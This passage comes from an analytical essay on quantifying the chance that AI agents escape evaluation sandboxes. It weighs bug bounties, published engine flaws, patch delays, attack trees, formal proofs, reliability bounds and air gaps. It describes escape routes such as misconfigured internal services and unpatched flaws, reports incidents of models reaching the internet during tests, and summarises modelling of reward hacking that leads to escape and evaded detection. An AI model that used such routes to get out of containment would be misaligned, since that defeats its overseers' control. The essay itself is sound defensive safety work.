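The limit is 3% if x is a hundredth of E, 26% if x is a tenth of E, and 95% if x equals E. For an agent that spends ten times as much as the hunters did, the limit is practically 100%, so the bounty provides no useful bound.

Suppose hunters did spend $1 million. A single run that costs $168, the median in the British institute's hardest test, would have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of escaping. But 100,000 such runs would cost $16.8 million, far more than the hunters spent, so the bounty would set no useful limit on the chance that at least one escapes.

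To show that the failure probability of one $168 run is at most one in a million, the hunters would have to spend about $500 million without success. Testing the sandbox directly would cost the same, because the same formula applies, but with a bounty the hunters pay for the testing. If they spent 5% of the reward, as in the example above, the developer would have to offer about $10 billion.

The constant rate is as doubtful here as it was for effort-based security measures. The $250,000 KVM flaw had been in Linux since 2010, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, yet nobody collected the reward for it in kvmCTF's first two years. Few people had looked, because most ordinary installations never use that part of the code.

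### Other reasons nobody claims a reward

A hunter with a working escape can sell it to a broker instead of reporting it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a broker that reportedly offered up to $3 million for Chrome attacks in 2024, twelve times Google's top reward. They warn that a broker wants an exclusive, reliable attack that works on real targets, while a bounty pays for enough evidence to repair the flaw. A hunter who could produce either might still be tempted to stay quiet. A broker's offer would be a better test of an escape's cost than a bounty if the public ever learned whether anyone had accepted it.

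Vercel paid the researcher Paulos Yibelo $50,000, its maximum reward, for a flaw that threatened many cloud companies. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports an engineer's social media comment that the flaw would fetch $1 million underground, though nobody had paid that price. Vercel's reward reflected only what the flaw was worth to Vercel. The company's chief technology officer suggested a shared fund for flaws of this kind.

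Usually nobody knows how many people looked, either. Pydantic is an exception, since it published the requests its first round received, almost 1.5 million from about 650 internet addresses. If the second round had drawn the same number and each request were an independent attempt, the rule of three would limit the chance of success to 1 in 500,000 per request. But most of those requests must have come from automated scripts, probably trying many variations on a few ideas. Pydantic warned that 1.5 million requests did not cover every way in.

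A larger reward doesn't reliably attract more people. Oyama and colleagues cite Sridhar and Ng's estimate, from more than 3,800 programme-months of data, that the number of reports depends only weakly on the size of the reward. Platforms have also made it harder to take part, by requiring deposits and working demonstrations and limiting submissions, because AI tools have flooded them with worthless reports. In the model, one such increase in the burden reduces the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. Those who remain work harder, but the total effort still falls, and the rules don't slow down criminals, who don't submit reports.

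The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026, and the Internet Bug Bounty paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. A bounty can therefore go unclaimed simply because its programme is not accepting reports.

The rules exclude many routes out of the sandbox. Dark Reading reports that kvmCTF doesn't cover flaws in QEMU, a program that often works alongside KVM. Pydantic excluded attacks on its hosting company, attacks on the other software that Monty depends on, and attempts to trick its staff. Vercel's broader rules covered its network controls as well as its virtual machines, because the year's incidents had shown that an agent can get out through a single overlooked network path.

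The flaw that won Vercel's top reward shows how much a bounty's wording matters. It was in the host machine's networking code, not in KVM, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. Google's kvmCTF pays only for flaws in KVM, so it probably would not have paid for this one. Even if its $250,000 reward went unclaimed for another decade, that would not show that flaws like this one are absent.

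Misconfiguration, which caused all four of Anthropic's incidents, is the hardest route for a bounty to cover. Outside hunters can't reach an AI developer's internal test environments, and a copy that engineers set up for a public contest is probably the most carefully configured one they have.

### Published flaws and late patches

Published flaws offer another way to estimate how often sandbox software fails. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. They counted the flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026 in each product's engine, the software that separates the code from the host. They also checked whether each engine's developers use fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs to see what breaks.

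| Engine | Type | Published flaws | Could affect the host | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | virtual machine | 2 | 2 | none |
| Cloud Hypervisor | virtual machine | 2 | 1 | limited |
| libkrun | virtual machine | 0 | 0 | none |
| gVisor | substitute kernel | 3 | 0 | continuous, public |
| runc | container | 4 | 4 | limited |

The fourth column counts flaws that could let code read, write or run something across the boundary and that the study classes as escapes. The study separately classes two gVisor flaws that leaked information about the host. There were seven such escape flaws in ten engine-years, or 0.7 per engine per year. Nobody had published a complete takeover of the host using any of the three in virtual-machine software.

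Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat libkrun as unmeasured and leave it out of their ranking, although it would come first by this count, because they found no fuzzing by its developers and hardly anyone else seems to have studied it. Zero published flaws in two years gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5 per year on the rate at which people publish flaws in libkrun, but it doesn't limit how many flaws libkrun has.

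The counts also exclude the host's kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws of all kinds in the same two years. Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrote in May that a flaw in the host's kernel allows an escape from a virtual machine only if the engine also has a flaw. In October, Yibelo disclosed the flaw from Vercel's challenge, which is in the host's kernel, not Firecracker. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that this flaw dates to 2008.

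The figures on patching are more useful, because they measure something that a developer controls. The teams behind Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. Companies that build products on these engines were much less consistent. One product, arrakis, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while twelve newer versions came out. The self-hosted version of e2b still lacked the patch for a serious Firecracker flaw 44 days after the patch came out. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, was up to date.

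A simple product turns such delays into a probability. If an engine has f published escape flaws per year and a product takes d days to install each repair, the share of the time in which the product has a known, unrepaired escape flaw is roughly

f × d / 365

Firecracker had one such flaw per year. At that rate, a sandbox would be open to a known escape about 12% of the time if patches took 44 days, and about 0.3% if they took one day. Developers should assume that a capable agent knows every published flaw, so 12% is alarming. Prompt patching reduces this exposure, but the formula leaves out zero-days, which no patching policy can remove.

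### Cheaper searches

Yibelo's team found the Vercel flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and paid less than $700 in model fees. The search took three days, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, and people chose the directions and checked the results. If two researchers each cost $1,000 a day, the total would be under $7,000, or about a seventh of the reward. This estimate leaves out the cost of any earlier searches that found nothing.

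The $700 also bought less than the first headlines suggested. On Vercel's production systems, the researchers showed only that they could read some of the host's memory. They took full control of a host only in their own lab, where they ran Firecracker without the extra confinement recommended for production.

SEC-bench, a benchmark built from past flaws in Chrome's engine, lists the original bounty beside the cost of running the AI model. In SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, the model reproduced six flaws with original bounties of $55,000 each, at a total cost of $44, or about $7 per flaw. Reproducing a known flaw is much easier than discovering one, so the $7 is not an estimate of what discovery costs. The open-weight model in SEC-bench's *OpenCode (v1.14.19) + Kimi K2.6 (high)* solved only 12 of 103 cases, which accounted for about 3% of the total bounty value.

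Costs don't fall with every new model, either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model's average cost per success was the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher, though it discovered several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices during the assessment.

Pesoli and colleagues explain why cheap candidates don't automatically mean cheap flaws. For a defender, the cost of each confirmed flaw is

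(cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) / number confirmed

Suppose that a model generates 1,000 candidate flaws for $1 each, that a person paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one, and that 50 turn out to be real. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,020, and making the model free would save only $20 of that. But an agent trying to leave a sandbox can test its candidates by trying them, without a person to check them, so its costs may fall faster than a defender's as models get cheaper.

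Google has already cut the base reward for a common class of Chrome flaws to $500. For Android, it raised some rewards and gave priority to flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. It still pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain, which suggests that it expects complete escapes to remain rare.

For a bound based on human effort, what matters is how much further the agent's money goes. If a dollar spent on AI finds flaws k times as fast as a dollar of the hunters' effort, the limit on the agent's chance of escape becomes

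1 − e^(−3kx/E)

| Agent's spending, as a share of the hunters' | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1/100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1/10 | 26% | 95% | no limit |
| 10 times | no limit | no limit | no limit |

No one has measured k for sandbox escapes. A tenfold advantage would raise a 3% limit to 26%, so a bounty that went unclaimed before hunters had good AI tools may provide very little evidence about an agent in 2026. Repeating the bounty would help, since hunters now use AI too, but they use publicly available models, and a developer's sandbox may hold a stronger, unreleased one.

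A developer could get a more useful number by recording the hunters' effort instead of guessing it from the reward. It could give selected hunters access to a copy of its test environment, including the shared services and network rules, provide computing time on its newest model, and log what they spend. If they spent $5 million without getting out, a run costing up to about $1,700 would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping from that copy, assuming a constant rate. To find misconfigurations, the developer could offer its own engineers a separate reward for every unintended connection they find in a real test environment, since they have access that outside hunters don't.

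## Could attack trees supply it?

Red teams, audits and bounties each measure one way out of a sandbox. A developer has to combine their results to get a single failure probability, and engineers often use tree diagrams for this.

Warhead designers use fault trees to trace an unwanted event back to its causes. Engineers can also use the trees to calculate the event's probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. The study also used event trees, which start with a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and follow it forwards as each safety system works or fails.

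An attack tree has the same structure, but the event at the top is an attacker's goal. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, starts from earlier work by Weiss on threat trees. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they are OR branches. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it, so these steps are AND branches.

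For two independent events A and B, the rules are

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both events happen. It makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small.

### Two layers and a misconfiguration

Suppose the event at the top is that an evaluation run reaches the open internet when it shouldn't. On one branch, the agent gets through both a container and the virtual machine around it. If each layer fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, this branch has a probability of 10^-6. On the other branch, somebody has misconfigured the environment and left a connection open, which affects one run in 10,000. The total is

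10^-6 + 10^-4 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-4

| Change to the sandbox | Both layers fail | Misconfiguration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 1.01 × 10^-4 |
| Each layer ten times stronger | 10^-8 | 10^-4 | 1.00 × 10^-4 |
| Half as many misconfigurations | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-5 | 5.1 × 10^-5 |
| No virtual machine | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-3 |

Making both layers ten times stronger could take years of engineering and would reduce the total by about 1%. Halving the number of misconfigurations would almost halve the total. The second layer is still worth having, because without it the total would be eleven times higher.

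### Guesses at the bottom

These figures are invented, but a developer could measure some of them. Red-team testing can support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for each layer. By the rule of three, the developer would have to audit 30,000 randomly chosen environments and find no opening to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on misconfigurations. After only 300 clean audits, the developer would have to enter 1% for this branch, and the total would be about 1% however well the layers had performed against the red team.

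Analysts ask experts when there are no measurements. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for attacks by criminals and governments who use AI. They did not study containment, but their study shows how much work it takes to get estimates from experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to help with one of nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. They used a version of the Delphi method, which according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026) dates from RAND in the 1950s. The experts made estimates separately, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. The full scenario called for 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and an explanation.

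The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a value a third of it. Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate several experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

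Language models are attractive as panelists because, as *Scalable Delphi* points out, nobody can fill in a model with hundreds of interdependent values one human panel at a time. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, because the estimates of AI risk would come from the same kind of system that poses the risk.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that it would be better to ask experts for the overall probability directly. This is plausible when every branch is a guess. If an attack needs five steps and the experts overestimate the probability of each by a factor of two, the product is 32 times too high. Splitting up the problem makes more sense for a sandbox, because the developer can at least measure the layers and the misconfigurations.

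### Branches nobody drew

Schneier says to build a tree by writing down every attack you can think of, giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this, possibly for months. He concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack."

A forgotten AND step makes the total too high, because the attacker has to do something that the analyst left out. A forgotten OR branch always makes it too low. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts organised by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current models of AI risk may therefore give only lower bounds, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

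Anthropic's incidents show how large the error can be. If its engineers had drawn the tree above with only the two layers and calculated a failure probability of one in a million per run, they would have expected 0.14 failures in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. Anthropic found three incidents, all through an open path. If that probability were correct and failures were independent, three or more would occur in only about one in 2,400 such reviews.

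Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis, the search for what could go wrong, among the most difficult and failure-prone steps in building a critical system. One reason is that a safety measure can introduce a new hazard. Engineers who fit a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay have to consider what happens when that system fails. Similarly, a sandbox designer who blocks the internet and provides an internal service for installing software has to add a branch for that service to the attack tree.

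### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

If engineers know that both layers share a component, such as the service at OpenAI, they can take it out of the two layers and give it its own branch. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Including them takes a lot of work, because a model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

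A mistake that two designers are both likely to make is harder to put in an attack tree than a shared service is. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

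Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. They failed together in 1,255, and in two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs were much worse than this average. One version failed 323 times and another, from the other university, failed 936 times, or slightly less than once in 1,000 tests. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in the same test about 0.3 times. The second program failed every time the first one did, so it would have been useless as a backup. A third version failed 260 times, but never in the same test as any of the nine versions from the other university. Engineers who assumed independence could have ended up with either kind of pair.

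The shared mistakes were subtler than careless slips. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said that backup versions could still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

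In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the same specification and ran 48 versions on a million tests. Two or more versions failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. They also tried every group of three versions, with the majority deciding the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. This threefold improvement is useful, but independent failures would have produced one of more than 800-fold.

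Using different AI models helps only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared code from twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models were more diverse, but they still failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would.

This evidence is indirect for sandboxes, because all the programs in these experiments did the same job. A container and a virtual machine do different jobs, so their designers may share fewer mistakes, but the same engineers may configure both. Testing can't establish whether failures are independent in very reliable software, and Butler and Finelli consider subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace testing (*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*).

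### A model of the Hugging Face incident

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when engineers can list a system's possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for AI systems in open-ended environments. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by someone who modelled loss of control at the British government's AI institute in 2024, says loss of control is hard to analyse. Containment failure is a narrower problem, and at least one group has quantified it.

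In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) divide an incident into five stages, all of which have to happen: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes containment, gains usable access to something outside, keeps that access for long enough, and avoids detection. The probability of each stage depends on factors such as the agent's capability and the strength of the controls. The paper's Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs for each of four sets of controls.

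| Controls | Simulated runs that ended in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| All controls strong | 0.3% |

Ozer and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, without fitting them to data or asking a panel of experts, and they warn that the percentages mean nothing outside the model. Even the lowest percentage is about 70 times the rate of harmful runs that Anthropic found in its July review.

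They put more trust in the comparison between controls, but that also depends on their choices. Their formula for the second stage is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

where p is the chance of escape, and capability and isolation weakness range from 0 to 1. The average capability in the simulation is 0.625. If isolation is perfect, its weakness is zero, and an agent of average capability that has taken a shortcut still escapes 29% of the time. With typical weak isolation, it escapes 53% of the time. Isolation can therefore never make much difference in this model, although disconnecting a real machine from every network ought to make a great deal. Monitoring seems more valuable partly because it affects two of the five stages.

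Ozer and colleagues checked their results by randomly changing every coefficient by up to 25%, 300 times. The combination of all the controls came out best every time. Apart from random noise in the simulation, no other result was possible, because the coefficients kept their signs, so a stronger control always reduced the risk, and the combined set was at least as strong as the others in every respect. The reduction in risk ranged from 74% to 98%, so the remaining risk varied by a factor of about 15 even with these modest changes.

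They also acknowledge that a single misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. The only factors shared by the stages in their model are the agent's capability and the strength of monitoring, so the model would underestimate the risk from such a mistake.

### Attackers who change branches

An agent can switch to another route when one stops working, whereas strengthening one part of a warhead doesn't make a fire move to another part.

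Suppose a developer's records show that agents used route A in 90% of their escape attempts and route B in 10%. Route A worked 30% of the time and route B 20%, so 29% of all attempts succeeded. The developer then repairs route A until it works only 1% of the time. If the tree keeps the old shares, the new success rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

which looks like a tenfold improvement. But if the agents all switch to route B, they will succeed 20% of the time. As in Brown and Cox's terrorism examples, an analyst can't change the defence and assume that the attacker's choices stay the same.

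One way around this is to put costs on the branches instead of probabilities. In Schneier's version, an OR takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND adds up the costs of its steps. In one example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably because the thief now hires thugs to make threats. Raising the cost of bribery by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40,000.

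This calculation already allows for the attacker's change of plan, which is its great advantage over fixed probabilities. Like a bug bounty, though, it produces a price, not a probability. It also assumes the attacker knows which branch is cheapest. An agent that explores dead ends first will spend more, so the cheapest branch gives a minimum cost.

Another approach, adversarial risk analysis, comes from game theory. Analysts estimate what an opponent wants and believes, then work out what it will probably do. Ozer and colleagues call this a natural next step for their own model. Applying it to an AI agent would be difficult, because nobody knows how to write down the agent's goals with any confidence. But after repairing route A, an AI developer can run the same model in a copy of the sandbox a thousand times and count how often the model takes route B, a test that a terrorism analyst can't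 run.

### Using a tree without its total

A tree can be useful before anyone assigns probabilities to it. Engineers can use it to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. The sandbox tree has two, one containing the failures of both layers and the other containing only the misconfiguration. Because the second set has one member, the misconfiguration is a single point of failure. The sandbox in the example would therefore break a no-single-fault rule like civil aviation's, whether the probability of a misconfiguration was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

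A tree can also show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Schneier drew one for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Users were debating how long their encryption keys should be, but the tree showed that stealing a message or a password from somebody's computer was much easier than breaking even the shorter keys. He also recommends using a tree to list the assumptions a system's security depends on, and recalculating it whenever someone discovers a new flaw.

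Rankings often need only rough numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of the total damage and still show that the same precaution would help most. In the sandbox tree, the developer should work on misconfigurations first even if it has overestimated their probability by a factor of 90, because they would still be more likely than a failure of both layers.

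The ranking is much more sensitive to shared failures. If 10% of the layers' failures have a common cause, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance of a misconfiguration. The developer would then have as much reason to look for causes of failure that the layers share as to audit its environments.

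## Could formal proof or physical disconnection support a number?

Warhead designers rely on a few simple, well-understood parts. A sandbox designer could do the same by making the critical software small enough to prove that it works. Alternatively, the designer could physically disconnect the sandbox from the network, so that much of the software no longer matters.

### Proving a kernel correct

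Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Testing can't cover every input, because even a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs.

seL4 is a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to a few essential jobs. According to the seL4 project, the binary code of its ARM and RISC-V versions provably does what the specification describes "and nothing more". The kernel also provides integrity, so nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality, so nobody can read it without permission. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a very skilled agent can't get through this kernel by finding a programming error in it.

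seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where faults could remain. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel in the right initial state. Engineers have reviewed the low-level code by hand. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels, through which a program can leak information by varying how long it takes to do something. The seL4 project also warns that some properties hold only on certain platforms and configurations.

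The assumption about devices would probably cause an AI developer the most trouble. Graphics processors and network cards usually read and write memory directly. The proof holds only if devices that do this are absent or work correctly, which in practice means verifying their drivers too. Verifying the driver for a modern graphics processor would be an enormous job.

The project also cautions that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In some configurations, seL4 can start a system so that it provably matches a written description of who may access what. This would catch an environment that differed from its description, but not a connection written into the description by mistake. Anthropic traced its open connection to a misunderstanding between two companies, which could cause that kind of mistake.

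### Assuming the model might do anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal proof to an agent framework, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. In the proof, the model is a procedure with no code inside, which may return any action the framework accepts. The proof checker, Dafny, must therefore confirm that the framework obeys its policy for every possible action, including ones no real model would choose.

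Moon and Varshney describe a simple abstract machine and prove that it never breaks the policy, whatever sequence of actions it receives. They then prove that every step of the real framework's operational model corresponds to a step of the abstract machine with the same action, so the operational model can't break the policy either.

The test used PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with only four kinds of action. The policy let an agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The Dafny verifier checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

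Unlike a red-team escape rate, this result doesn't go out of date when a better model arrives. But it covers only actions that pass through the framework. The proof doesn't extend to the host's kernel, the hardware or the software that runs Python, and a better model is more likely to find flaws in those. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend keeping an ordinary sandbox underneath.

The guarantee also depends on the framework tightly limiting what the model can do. Many cybersecurity evaluations need to let the model run any command, and the proof then establishes almost nothing about what those commands will do.

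The policy can also be wrong. At OpenAI in July, a proof that sandboxes could contact only the approved internal service might have remained true throughout, because the flaw was in that service.

Even a policy that looks right can fail to restrict anything. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications, and in one version of the process, the models left blank a field that a safety rule referred to. The rule was then true only because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three checks meant to catch bad specifications.

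### A channel that may be perfect

A proof gives engineers reason to believe that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, but it doesn't give them a failure rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, by Littlewood and Rushby (2012), expresses that belief as a number that engineers can combine with a failure rate.

The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. Someone might claim that this simpler system was flawless, which would not be a plausible claim about the software.

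Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters, however long it ran. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If B is perfect, the two can't both fail. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. So the probability that both fail is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

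Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be unsafe, because an input that is hard for one program is often hard for another. But whether B has a flaw does not vary from one demand to the next, so learning that it has one doesn't change the chance that A will fail on a particular demand, provided that p_A is known.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one misunderstanding may have spoiled both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the probability of such a shared fault, in which case they assume that the whole system fails. With C at 10^-5, p_A at 10^-3 and p_B at 10^-2, the bound is about

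10^-5 + 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 2 × 10^-5

Reducing each system's failure probability to 10^-4 would reduce the product to 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a probability below 10^-5 for common-cause faults, so this method could not support a claim of one in a million there.

A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 shows why assessors are cautious about C. Two of the aircraft's engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated as healthier couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate backup device was monitoring the fuel levels and working, but the requirements blocked its warning unless both computers had failed.

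### Two barriers around a sandbox

Suppose every message leaving a sandbox has to pass the ordinary network controls (A) and then a small, formally verified filter (B), either of which can block a forbidden message. Suppose also that red-team testing supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 on A's failure probability, and that C is 10^-5. The table gives upper bounds for different levels of confidence in B.

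| Chance that the filter has a flaw | Escape per attempt | Any escape in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 0.10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 0.011% |

The limit in the last column levels off near the chance that the flaw exists, as it would for any possible fixed flaw. By comparison, 100,000 independent attempts, each with a 2 × 10^-5 chance of success, would give an 86% chance of at least one escape.

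Over a year of testing, the limit on the probability of an escape therefore comes almost entirely from the engineers' doubt that the filter is perfect. To claim a one-in-a-million chance of any escape, they would have to be 99.9999% sure that it was. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B, the probability of imperfection, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

Perfection is a strong assumption. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have a tiny failure rate instead of none.

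The main difficulty with a sandbox is that an agent can react to what it finds. If it discovers a flaw in the filter, it may work much harder on the network controls. Suppose that it then gets through them one time in ten. The bound rises to

10^-5 + 10^-1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3

which is fifty times higher, with the same two barriers. The assumption that a flaw in B says nothing about A suits a reactor, because the reactor doesn't know about the flaw.

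The red team could deal with this by assuming the filter is open and testing the network controls against an agent that has been told this. The result would then be the right value to multiply by p_B, but only for that model and budget.

The calculation also requires that both barriers protect every way out. An approved service with its own internet connection would bypass both, as would a cable that someone plugged in on the wrong side. C has to include such routes, and a developer that has audited only 300 environments for unintended connections can't justify setting C much below 1%.

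Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby have good reasons to recommend simple, highly assured guards around AI systems that nobody fully understands. A reactor's protection system measures a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and doesn't need a detailed model of the core. Similarly, a filter can check the destination of each message without a model of why the agent sent it.

### Certificates from logged data

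In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) estimate an agent's risk from logs of ordinary work. Their filter sits between the agent and its tools. Engineers describe each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has permission to write there. The logs show how often each action in each situation led to each outcome.

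Because the logs are finite, the method puts a margin of error around every estimated probability. It then calculates the chance of harm for the worst possible agent, using the worst probabilities within those margins. If the result is over the risk budget, the filter forbids more actions until the result is within budget. The file-system test produced a certificate, with 95% confidence, that no agent behind the filter has more than a 5% chance of causing a defined harm within ten actions.

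That claim specifies the event, the exposure unit, the conditions and the confidence, so it is a proper failure probability. It also applies to any model that uses the same tools under the same conditions.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter with a scripted agent and six set-ups of small language models, each in 150 episodes. An attacker tried to hijack the agent in 39 of each set of 150. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% without the filter, depending on the agent, and fell to zero across all 1,050 episodes with it. The 95% upper limit on the unsafe share with the filter is 2% for each agent and 0.29% for their average, which matches the rule of three. One model completed its task in 38.7% of episodes with the filter, up from 3.3%, because the filter stopped it from skipping a required step.

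These limits are far from one in a million, and more logs would help only slowly, because halving a margin takes four times as many observations. For 100 combinations of situation and action, each with two possible outcomes, Baheri and Wei's formula gives a margin of about two percentage points when a combination has been observed 10,000 times. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 4 trillion observations of each combination.

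The certified risk in the file-system test was zero to two decimal places. The filter blocked the actions that could lead to harm according to the engineers' list of possible outcomes, so this result depends on the list being complete. A zero-day would be missing from the list, and the certificate would still show zero even if reading an ordinary file could give an agent control of the machine.

The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed one fact, their statistical check found a problem in four of the seven cases it could test. They note that the check can reject a set of facts but never prove it sufficient. If history can shift the outcome probabilities by even half a percentage point, the risk of a ten-step task can rise by as much as five percentage points, which was the whole budget.

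### Unplugging the network

After July's break-in, several security specialists called for an air gap, which means running models on machines with no physical connection to the internet or other networks. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore" (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos also wanted a complete air gap (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*). Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University compared the precautions needed to those of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses (AFP, 2026, *Has AI become too powerful?*).

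OpenAI had called its own test environment "highly isolated", although models could install software through an internal service that opened a route to the internet. An air gap would have removed that route. It would also make software misconfigurations much less dangerous, because a wrong setting can't connect a machine that has no cable or radio. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests at Irregular, an outside evaluator, because of a wrong setting in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

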